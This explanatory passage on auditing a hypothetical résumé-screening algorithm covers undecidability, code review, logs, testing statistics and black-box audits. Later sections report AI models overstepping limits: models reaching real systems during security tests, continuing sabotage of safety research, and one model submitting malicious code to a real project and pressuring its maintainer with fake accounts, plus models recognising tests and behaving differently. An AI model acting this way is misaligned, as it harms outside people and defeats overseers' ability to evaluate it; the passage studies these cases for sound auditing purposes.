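No tool can correctly determine, for every program and every specification, whether the two match. The reason goes back to the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s. The problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will stop or run forever.

Suppose someone had a program H that could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. They could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

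Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost everything an examiner might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property depends on what a program does rather than on how its text is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever pass an applicant. They could use it to solve the halting problem for any program A and any input:

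1. Write a new program, T. When T receives a résumé, it first runs A on the chosen input and ignores the result. It then runs an ordinary screener that passes some applicants.
2. If A stops, T goes on to behave exactly like the ordinary screener, so it passes somebody. If A runs forever, T never reaches a decision and passes nobody.
3. Give the text of T to the checker. If the answer is that T would pass somebody, A stops. If the answer is that T would pass nobody, A runs forever.

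The checker can't exist, because it would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. The same argument works for other behavioural properties, with a program that has the property in place of the ordinary screener. If a program that runs forever already has the property, the argument uses a program that lacks it instead.

The theorem shows that no single method works on all programs, but it is still possible to prove something about a particular program, as with the gender field. *Accountable Algorithms* goes too far when it infers that observers can never be certain a system has a property unless its designers built the system to guarantee it. The six lines above are a counterexample, since nobody designed them with a proof in mind. The article's view is much more convincing as practical advice, because a large program written without verification in mind can be hopelessly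 difficult to verify. A buyer can ask the vendor to write the important parts in a form that makes proofs easier, or to supply the proofs.

Code analysis tools get around the theorem by accepting some wrong answers. A cautious tool reports anything that might break a rule, including many harmless lines, so a clean report proves that the code follows the rule, provided the tool's assumptions hold. A tool that reports only what it recognises as a fault raises fewer false alarms but can miss real faults, as happened with Heartbleed. An auditor who reads "no issues found" needs to know which type of tool produced the report.

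### What AI has changed about code review

AI models can now read large programs and find serious faults that people had missed for decades. In 2026, the security firm Calif found a 21-year-old flaw in PHP, a programming language used by perhaps 70% of websites. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs*, the firm's researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude about 20 old reports of similar flaws, turned them into a list of types of mistake, and had the model search PHP's source code for them.

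A more serious case followed on 21 October 2026, when the PHP project fixed two critical flaws that could let an outsider run their own code on a server. In one of them, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could cause PHP to leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

People had come close to finding this flaw before. Calif's *php2shell* describes a related discovery in 2004 and a seemingly harmless bug report in 2020. The problem came up again in 2024 in connection with an outside audit. Calif credits the auditors with noticing it, while The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) credits a developer who was fixing another issue the auditors had reported. Work on the flaw stalled because nobody found a way to exploit it at the time and PHP's security team struggled to choose between fixes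 that each had drawbacks.

Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. It is hard to say how much the AI contributed. Calif expected to find nothing critical because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI, and the PHP Foundation had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to scan the code earlier in the year. Calif's researchers succeeded after asking questions based on the 2004 discovery. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used only generally available models and thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. A clean AI review is therefore still weak evidence that a program has no serious flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws less than a month after the October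 fixes, and that one of them came from an incomplete October fix.

The change in cost is clearer. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave an OpenAI model the source code of WordPress, a popular program for running websites. In just over ten hours and for about $25, the model found a flaw and worked out how to use it to run code on the server.

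Checking the results of a static examination takes more work, and often involves running the program. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that no report gets a verdict until a member of the team has read it and tried to reproduce it.

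The number of known flaws has grown quickly. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites one tracker that had listed 97,664 for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. At mid-year, forecasters expected roughly 66,000 for 2026, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck believes that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the surge in reported flaws. That is plausible, but direct evidence is limited. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* attributes only 1,061 flaws from the first half of the year to AI-assisted discovery, although finders don't always disclose their methods. APNIC also mentions changes in how people report flaws. Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

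The main consequence for an employer is that old reviews are less useful. If the screener's vendor presents a 2024 report in which experts found no critical flaws in the code, the employer should ask for a new one.

AI review is probably less decisive for questions about fairness than for security flaws. Almost everyone agrees that a stranger shouldn't be able to run code on the vendor's server, and an examiner can confirm the flaw by running code there. A model could easily identify the agency rule too, but someone would still have to decide whether it is a fault.

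### Reading a learned model

The line `score = model.score(text)` matters most to applicants, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about who will pass. *Accountable Algorithms* explains that the source code of a machine-learning system shows how the system learns, while the decision rule comes from the data. Two vendors could use the same code with different weights and reject different people.

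The code that trained the model is more informative, though mainly about the developers' aims. It might show that they trained the model to predict managers' past ratings, or that they removed names from the résumés first. An examiner could object to using past ratings as the target without seeing any of the model's decisions.

How much the weights show depends on the type of model. Suppose the screener used this simple formula:

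**score = 30 + 4y + 20q − 12g**

Here *y* is years of relevant experience, up to 10; *q* is 1 if the applicant has a required qualification and 0 if not; and *g* is 1 if they have a career gap and 0 if not. An examiner can see at once that a gap lowers the score by as much as three years of experience raise it. They can also prove that nobody with a gap and without the qualification can reach 60, since the highest score such an applicant can get, with ten years of experience, is 58.

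The weights in a neural network work in combination. One small part might calculate max(0, *g* + *c* − 1), where *g* is 1 for someone with a gap and *c* is 1 for someone who has changed careers. The result is 1 for people with both and 0 for everyone else. If a later weight multiplies that result by −25, the model penalises only the combination. The weight on *g* is positive, so an examiner who looked at it alone could easily think that a gap helps. The four cases here can be worked through by hand, but a large language model has billions of weights in many layers. To find out what they do together, researchers usually have to run the model and study its activations.

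An auditor who can't interpret a large model's weights can still compare hashes of two weight files to confirm that the model a laboratory tested in March is the one the vendor is selling in June. This works only if the weights stay fixed. Some systems keep learning from each new decision, so a copy can be out of date before an auditor finishes studying it.

Training data can be easier to read than weights. Suppose the managers whose ratings trained the screener approved 30% of applicants without a career gap but only 12% of those with one. The examiner then has good reason to suspect that the model gives lower scores to applicants with gaps, but not proof. People with gaps may also have had less experience, and the model may have learned to rely on that instead. The examiner can also find groups with few examples in the data, such as nurses in a dataset made up mostly of office workers.

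Sometimes the data show that a claim is poorly supported. If the vendor measured its 75% hit rate on 1,000 résumés, and 400 of them also appear in the training data, the model may have done well on those 400 partly because it had already seen the managers' ratings of them. An examiner can find the overlap by comparing the test and training files. The true hit rate for new applicants might still be 75%, but the vendor's test is not good evidence for it.

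## Dynamic examination: studying a system while it runs

An examiner who has read every line of the screener's code still has to run its model to find out how it will score a particular résumé. *Accountable Algorithms* divides dynamic examination into observation, in which an analyst watches a program handle the inputs that arrive in ordinary use, and testing, in which the analyst chooses the inputs.

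Observation shows what the system did to real people. If an employer's résumé screener handled 50,000 applications last year, the records show how the version in use treated real inputs. But the examiner can't choose those inputs, so can't easily separate causes. People with career gaps may have scored lower because of the gap or because they had less experience. A tester can separate the two by submitting the same résumé with and without the gap, and can do this before the screener rejects anyone. But the tester has to think of testing for gaps, and may run the screener in conditions that differ from the employer's.

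People can also miss a fault while a system is in use. The Therac-25, a medical radiation machine, gave patients unsafe doses in six accidents because of a subtle software bug, and three patients died. Overconfident engineers and operators didn't recognise the problem even after several accidents.

### Logs as evidence

Most observation relies on logs. Logs can be tampered with, and they contain only what the programmers told the program to record. If the screener logs decisions but not scores, an examiner can't find out later how many people missed the cut-off by one point.

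A log can also be too large for anyone to read. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but left out a set containing a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

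Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the wider search works. If it missed a quarter of such incidents at random, it would still have about a 32% chance of catching all four. An examiner could learn more by planting 100 realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Records from outside the system are a useful check, as when an auditor compares the vendor's log with the employers' own files. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

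### How much testing can cover

A tester would ideally try every possible input. A simplified résumé screener that reads only 30 yes-or-no fields, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence, would have 2^30 possible inputs, or about 1.07 billion. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 12 days. Each extra field doubles the time, so 60 fields would take about 37 million years. A real résumé has thousands of characters, so a tester cannot try every possible one.

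Testers can save a great deal of work by covering small combinations of fields. Eight well-chosen applications can cover every combination of answers to any two of the 30 fields, so they would expose a fault that appears whenever an applicant has two particular features. They could still miss the agency rule in the screener's code, which caps the score of applicants from one recruitment agency who have long career gaps. That rule changes the decision only if the résumé would otherwise have passed. If the only test applicant with both features has a weak résumé, the screener rejects them anyway and the test doesn't reveal the rule.

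Programmers also use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's lines that run during testing. One application from that agency, with a long enough gap, runs every line of the six-line function that decides who passes. The vendor could truthfully report 100% line coverage after that one test and still know almost nothing about how the model scores people.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Testers can't try everything, so they sample. If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, by the same arithmetic an auditor uses for a sample of log records. If a large job site ran the screener on ten million applications a day, that limit would still allow about 3,000 failures a day. The site would need about 30 million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one a day.

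Someone also has to recognise each failure. A crash is obvious, but to spot a wrongful rejection, a person has to decide what the right answer was. At five minutes a résumé, one reader would need more than 800 hours to check 10,000 decisions.

The 0.03% limit applies to actual use only if three conditions hold, any of which can fail: the test inputs resemble the real ones, the system doesn't change, and it behaves the same way in tests as in use.

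### Rare and hostile inputs

An average can hide a group that the screener treats badly. If one applicant in 500 has a name with accents that the parser might garble, 10,000 random applications will include about 20 of them. If all 20 tests come back clean, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate for that group is likely below about 14%. Showing that it is likely below 1% takes about 300 clean tests on people with such names.

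Random sampling is almost useless against people who choose their inputs to make the system fail. A back door is a hidden change to a program that makes it misbehave when it receives a special input known only to an attacker. Suppose a dishonest programmer makes the screener pass any résumé that contains a certain string of eight letters. There are about 209 billion eight-letter strings, so random tests will almost never include the right one. If the programmer sells the string to 1,000 applicants, the failure rate in use jumps even though the software hasn't changed.

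The choice of test situation matters for AI models too. UK AISI tested whether several Claude models would sabotage research on AI safety, and found no unprompted sabotage. But when the researchers gave the models work in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. The first result was accurate, but a buyer who saw only that result might have wrongly concluded that none of the models would take part in sabotage.

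### Updates and drift

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust their models and the surrounding software, and users change their behavior. The screener's performance can drift even if the vendor changes nothing. If its model learned to give polished writing higher scores and most applicants start polishing their résumés with AI, the scores will be less useful for telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

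Updates don't always improve behaviour. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches people through software they rely on. An examiner who had cleared an earlier model would have needed to test the new one from scratch.

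An examiner can detect such changes by running the same test résumés after every update. Because the inputs stay the same, a difference in the results suggests a change in the software, or chance variation if its outputs are partly random. The fixed set can't reveal a change in the applicants, so the examiner also needs fresh samples from time to time.

Detecting small changes requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the hit rate has fallen from 75% to 70%, an examiner needs about 1,250 suitable applicants in each of two separate samples. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, an employer has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter alarm threshold would prevent most of these, but the employer would take longer to detect a real decline.

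Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the audit schedule to how fast each part of a system changes. They would have auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review the system after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. The screener's vendor could build some of this monitoring into the program with assertions, which are statements that stop the program if an assumption is false, such as the assumption that a score lies between 0 and 100. Assertions can check inputs that no tester thought of, but they catch only the faults that a programmer anticipated.

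### Random outputs

If the screener's model picks its words partly at random, testing a résumé once shows little about how the screener usually treats it. A résumé that passes 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so even ten identical results don't show that the decision is stable. Some vendors let testers turn the randomness off, which makes results easier to repeat, but the tested system then differs from the one that screens the employer's applicants.

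Repeating a test is also no substitute for varying it. An examiner who runs 100 résumés 100 times each gets 10,000 results and learns a lot about how the system handles those 100 résumés, but much less about how it handles other résumés than if they had run 10,000 different ones once each.

*Accountable Algorithms* points out that randomness can hide misconduct, since any result the process could have produced looks legitimate. Suppose a weak applicant has a 20% chance of passing each run of a screener. An employee who runs it up to ten times and keeps the first pass has about an 89% chance of getting the applicant through. The one result on file would look like ordinary luck. The examiner therefore needs a log of every run, and the random starting value for each, to reproduce the decision and check that nobody reran the screener until the applicant passed.

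### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also notice signs that a situation is artificial and act differently as a result. UK AISI calls a model's recognition that it is being evaluated "evaluation awareness" and considers it a key problem for tests of this kind. In its tests of models from 2025, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both could tell tests from real use when the researchers asked, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognise one.

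UK AISI's July 2026 incident led to more detailed measurements. The institute had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model described the maintainer, a real person, as part of the simulation.

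In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run from just before the model submitted the code. They restarted models from a summary of the earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. A simulator produced the responses, so nothing reached the internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers asked it directly, with about four or more clarifications, it usually answered that attacking would do harm and was out of scope. They then added a section telling it not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

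The researchers built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether this was a rare event. In each one, they gave a model a security challenge with a specified target. They then counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 500 | 60% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 300 | 32% |
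| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 200 | 8% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 500 | 7% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 500 | 1% |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 300 | 0.3% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 300 | 0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 500 | 0% |

The Claude models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5. They also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

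A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, recognises a fraction *r* of tests, and attacks in a fraction *a* of the rest. The examiner measures:

**measured attack rate = (1 − r) × a**

For Mythos 5, with *r* at 2%, *a* would be about 61%. If a newer model had the same *a*, recognition could explain its score of 0.3% only if it recognised about 99.5% of the tests. A mixture of more recognition and a lower *a* is more plausible. A model that recognised 90% of tests and attacked in 3% of the others would also score 0.3%, but in similar real work it might attack ten times as often as that score suggests. The researchers can't measure *r* reliably by reading what a model writes, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. When they asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as a test of alignment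 45% of the time.

The replays are another reason for caution, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack in them, although they almost never delivered one in the new scenarios. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the replays began with an attack already in progress and counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked in either experiment, but its true rate may still be above 0%. If its 300 runs were independent, its true rate in such scenarios would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But these were three runs of each of 100 scenarios, and the limit is about 3% if runs of the same scenario always go the same way.

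Recognition can also raise the measured rate, because a model that concludes its targets are fake may attack them more readily than it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. It would still be a mistake to dismiss the 32%, because models sometimes describe real situations as fake. Mythos 5 called its target simulated when the target was a real person, and OpenAI has reported statements of this kind in 0.76% of its models' internal work outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

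An examiner can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise. For a screener built on a language model, the examiner could mix invented résumés that list plausible past employers and contain the usual spelling mistakes into the employer's ordinary applications.

### Using the code to choose tests

Reading the code first can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. An examiner who finds the agency rule can test it with four applications instead of 15,000 random ones. They can submit a résumé that scores 85 from the agency and from elsewhere, once with a 24-month gap and once with a 25-month gap in each case. If the code they read is the code in use, only the application from the agency with the 25-month gap should fail. Because the code also cuts off each résumé at 8,000 characters, the examiner can test the effect by placing a required qualification just before the cut and then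 just after it.

Reading the code can also reduce the number of tests needed for full coverage. If an auditor can prove that only five of the simplified screener's 30 fields affect the decision, 32 tests cover every case that matters. The proof is essential because a field that looks irrelevant may affect the score elsewhere in the code.

Test results can also help an examiner decide which code to read. If two-column résumés score 20 points lower than the same text in one column, the fault may be in the parser. Without the test, the examiner might never have suspected the parser, because it is a library that the vendor didn't write.

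Someone reading the code can find a branch that no applicant has triggered yet, or prove that the gender field never affects a decision. Tests can't establish either for a real screener, because there are too many possible résumés to try. But reading the code can't establish the 75% hit rate, which depends on the model's weights, on who applies and on whom a panel would call suitable. The examiner has to measure that rate by running the screener on real applications.

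## Black-box access: what inputs and outputs can show

Many examiners can't read a system's code or weights and have to rely on its inputs and outputs. This "black-box access" can be generous or very restrictive, so an auditor should settle the terms before agreeing to the work.

### The terms of access

The auditor first needs to know who chooses the inputs. Cen and Alur define black-box access as being able to run a system on inputs of the auditor's choice, which is more than getting a file of past decisions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the system's owner prepares a pool of inputs and the auditor picks from it. This limits how much the answers reveal about the model, since a rival who collected enough answers could copy it. But it also lets the owner leave out awkward cases. If the pool for the résumé screener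 contains nobody with a career gap, the auditor can't test how the screener treats such applicants.

The number of queries matters too, because many services limit how fast a customer can send them or charge for each one. *CAFÉ* (2025), a method for checking whether a model has "unlearned" something, uses between 6,240 and 31,200 queries to examine one target on 240 test cases. At one cent a query, that would cost between $62 and $312. An auditor checking the screener's 75% hit rate also has to pay a panel to read the résumés, which may cost more than the queries.

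An auditor also learns much more from scores than from decisions. If the passing score is 60 and a woman's name lowers a résumé's score by three points, the decision changes only for résumés that would otherwise have scored 60, 61 or 62. An auditor who sees only "pass" or "reject" will find no effect on a résumé that scores 85 with one name and 82 with the other.

Finally, the auditor may be testing a different version from the one employers use. A vendor might set up a separate test service and forget to update it, or deliberately run a better-behaved model there.

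### Ways to collect the evidence

A matched pair is two inputs that differ in one attribute, like the résumés with white-sounding and Black-sounding names that Bertrand and Mullainathan sent to employers. If the screener always gives the same résumé the same score, but accepts one version in a pair and rejects the other, then the changed attribute caused the different decision for that résumé. The pair doesn't show how the screener treats the men and women who actually apply, because their résumés also differ in other ways.

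Some systems respond to a person's whole history rather than to a single file. To study a website that recommends jobs, an auditor can create "sock puppets", fake accounts that software operates to imitate real users. The accounts might differ only in stated gender and run the same searches at the same time. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes a project called XRay that used fake Gmail accounts to work out which emails had triggered which advertisements. Identical accounts may see different things by chance, so the auditor needs some of them to measure this variation. Even then, the results may not hold for real users, who have years of history.

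Scraping means using software to collect what a site displays. Le Merrer and colleagues discuss a program that visits websites without clicking anything, then checks whether they recorded the visitor's consent to cookies anyway. An auditor could also scrape the list of candidates that a job site displays to recruiters. The list would show who ranked highly, but the auditor couldn't compare those people with candidates the site never displayed.

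Users can also donate their own data, for example by sending an auditor the decisions they received. This shows what happened to real people in ordinary use, but people choose whether to donate, so donors may not represent all users. Suppose the screener passes 30% of men and 25% of women, and 10% of the people it passes donate their results, compared with 30% of those it rejects. The pass rates among donors would be 12.5% for men and 10% for women. The auditor would see a gap of 2.5 percentage points instead of 5, even though men and women with the same result were equally likely to donate.

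### How many applicants an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor can draw random samples of real applicants and wants to know whether the screener passes men and women at different rates. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. If the true rates are 30% and 25%, the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call 80% power. The number needed in each group is:

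**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75] ÷ (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual decisions vary within each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, an auditor needs about four times as many applicants to detect a gap half as large.

Matched pairs can reduce the number greatly, because each résumé serves as its own comparison. Pairs in which both versions pass or both fail don't help to show which name does better. If *D* is the share of pairs with different decisions and *d* is the net difference in pass rates, the auditor needs roughly this many pairs:

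**pairs = 7.84 × D ÷ d²**

For a net difference of 5 percentage points, the formula gives:

| Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| **40%** | 1,250 |
| **20%** | 630 |
| **10%** | 310 |
| **7%** | 220 |

In the last row, 6% of the résumés might pass only with a man's name and 1% only with a woman's. The auditor would then need 440 submissions, instead of 2,500 with separate groups. In the first row, the two decisions in a pair are no more related than decisions about two different résumés, so matching doesn't reduce the number of submissions needed. This could happen if the screener's outputs were very random.

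Auditors need even fewer pairs of résumés if they can see scores. If a woman's name lowers the score by 2 points on average, and the change varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 50 pairs are enough (7.84 × 5² ÷ 2²).

The saving applies only if the auditor wants to measure the effect of the name. Women might pass less often because the screener penalises career gaps, which are more common among women. A comparison of real applicants would include that effect, but a matched pair would miss it if both versions had the same career gap.

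### Behaviour as legal evidence

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the least an auditor should get, because testing a finished system shows what it does. Other things a company could offer, such as its training data, its training procedure or the untrained design of its model, don't show this, because each is compatible with many different finished models. The auditor can run the test before anyone relies on the system and reuse it on competing products and later models. The test also exposes few trade secrets.

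Black-box evidence suits laws that concern results, such as New York City's Local Law 144. An auditor can estimate by sampling how often a hiring tool selects people from each group. Because the law covers the tool's impact rather than how it works, Cen and Alur see no clear need for stronger access. They accept that black-box evidence can't establish what a developer intended, which much of American law takes into account. Other researchers think that such evidence is generally not enough for a rigorous audit.

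Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. The choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose a rule allows a screener's pass rates for men and women to differ by at most 5 percentage points, and in samples of 100 men and 100 women the screener passes 30 men and 25 women. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −7 to 17 points. This evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption, so the screener passes the audit if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't.

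A vendor that is presumed compliant has a reason to release as little data as possible, while one that has to prove compliance has a reason to release more. Local Law 144's rules require enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify the presumption. If the presumption is that there is no gap, a perfectly fair tool can meet this requirement only by chance, because a test can reject that presumption but can't confirm it.

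### How many queries are enough

Cen and Alur leave open how many queries an audit requires, a question known as query complexity. The sample-size formula gives one answer for a simple gap between two groups. An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers may need fewer. Suppose the screener passes everyone with at least a certain number of months' experience, from 0 to 1,023. By repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range, the auditor will find the cut-off in ten queries and can then calculate the pass rate for any group whose experience is on record.

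The shortcut works because the auditor knows what kind of rule to look for. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that the shortcut can disappear entirely. They consider a company that may change its model after the audit, provided the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. If the company's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the auditor can't use one answer to predict another, and no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. Many modern models are nearly that flexible.

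The result concerns what an auditor can guarantee against a hostile company. An honest vendor's screener probably treats similar résumés similarly, so choosing queries carefully may still save effort. Researchers can measure the saving by experiment. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), for example, rates methods for auditing language models by how many queries they need before their average error over 20 runs falls below a target.

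*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports simulations with 1,650 small classifiers in which extra queries helped more than extra access when the auditor was estimating a gap between groups. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the auditor's own model was large enough to use them. Seeing inside the classifiers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. That makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs.

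The vendor could also evaluate most of the cases. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol that uses somewhat more than black-box access to check a claimed average. If the auditor wants to catch an error of size *g*, the vendor evaluates on the order of 1/*g*² cases and the auditor on the order of 1/*g*. For an error of one percentage point, those figures are 10,000 and 100, ignoring constant factors. Checking the 75% hit rate this way could be much less work for the auditor, because each case needs a human judgement.

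### Testing one property or investigating freely

Le Merrer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box audit, one named after British police officers, or "bobbies", and the other after Sherlock Holmes. In a "Bobby" audit, the auditor tests one precisely stated property, like an officer checking for illegally parked cars. For example, if a travel company says its site lists flights from cheapest to most expensive, an auditor can run searches and look for a more expensive flight listed above a cheaper one. A single example refutes the claim, and anyone can repeat the search. If the auditor finds no example, they can only put a statistical limit on how common violations are, unless they have tried every possible search.

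In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor tries to work out how a system behaves, without a stated property to test. The auditor collects many of the system's inputs and outputs, uses them to build an imitation called a surrogate, and studies the surrogate. One team used several smartphones to collect Uber's prices and waiting times in different places, then built simple models to predict how much the company would raise its prices over the next five minutes.

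A surrogate can mislead because it only imitates the screener. It might predict 95% of the screener's decisions and still miss the agency rule, because that rule affects so few applicants. It might also rely on a pattern that the screener doesn't use. An auditor should therefore state any interesting finding from the surrogate as a precise claim and test it on the real screener.

The two kinds also differ as evidence. Le Merrer and colleagues, writing about French civil law, expect the result of a Bobby audit to carry as much weight as the same fact found by hand. They could not predict how much weight a judge would give to a surrogate, because no court had considered the question. But a Bobby audit can carry more legal risk for the auditor, because it often uses real people's data. An auditor who submits résumés found online may breach privacy law, and a judge may refuse to consider the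 results. The judge may still admit them if the breach was necessary to prove the case and proportionate to what was at stake. Someone without permission from the law or the company can also get into trouble for breaking a site's terms of use, as scrapers and sock puppets often do.

### Differences without causes

If the screener rejects a résumé with a career gap and passes the same résumé without one, the auditor knows that the gap mattered but not why. An engineer may have written a rule about gaps, the model may have learned to penalise them from managers' ratings, or the parser may have misread the dates. Without knowing which, the auditor can't tell the vendor what to fix.

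A company that accepts an audit's result can sometimes find the cause itself. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used only inputs and outputs to test three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. All three were least accurate on darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM accepted the findings and promised improvements. About two years later, a follow-up found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in the systems from the first test.

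An auditor with only black-box access doesn't learn how the system responds to untested inputs, and has little help in deciding which inputs to test. Someone who has read the code knows to test the recruitment agency.

### Whether a matched pair isolates race or gender

A matched pair may not show what would have happened to the same applicant if they had been of another race or gender, although people often describe it that way. Changing an entry in a form or the name on a résumé may not be a meaningful way to change a person's race or gender.

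Auditors also have to decide what to change. Geiger and colleagues ask whether "race" in an audit means how people identify themselves, the colour of their skin, or how someone else sees them. These can differ for the same person. A name is also a poor stand-in for race alone, since it may suggest age, religion or social class.

Race and gender also affect which schools people attend, who offers them a first job and whether they take time off to raise children. If the auditor keeps all this fixed and changes only the name, the new résumé may describe a kind of person who is very rare. The comparison also leaves out many of the disadvantages that people worry about. And changing only the gender field will miss any penalty for other signs of gender in the résumé.

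A defender of matched pairs can reply that the test is useful for answering a narrower question. Whatever race is, an employer shouldn't reject a résumé with one name and accept an otherwise identical résumé with another. The auditor can use many names for each group, ask a separate set of people what those names suggest to them, and report "the effect of these names" instead of "the effect of race".

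That reply is convincing when the auditor finds a difference but much weaker when the auditor finds none. Suppose the screener passes 30% of the men who apply and 25% of the women, but swapping names on their résumés changes the pass rate by only 1 point. Most of the 5-point difference then comes from something else in the résumés. Some of it may reflect skills the job needs, and some may come from a penalty for career gaps that has nothing to do with the job. Swapping names can't separate the two. The auditor would have to vary the other features, and someone would have to decide which of them an employer may fairly use.

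### Answers prepared for the auditor

Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice, although they list protection against manipulation as future work. The guarantee holds only if the operator treats the auditor like everyone else.

Meta's handling of scam advertisements in Japan shows how an operator can prepare for a test. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised that Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching its public advertisement library. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Internal documents described the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta replied that this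 was not misleading, because it had removed the advertisements from its platforms altogether. Even so, the results of those searches were no longer a fair sample of the advertisements on the platforms.

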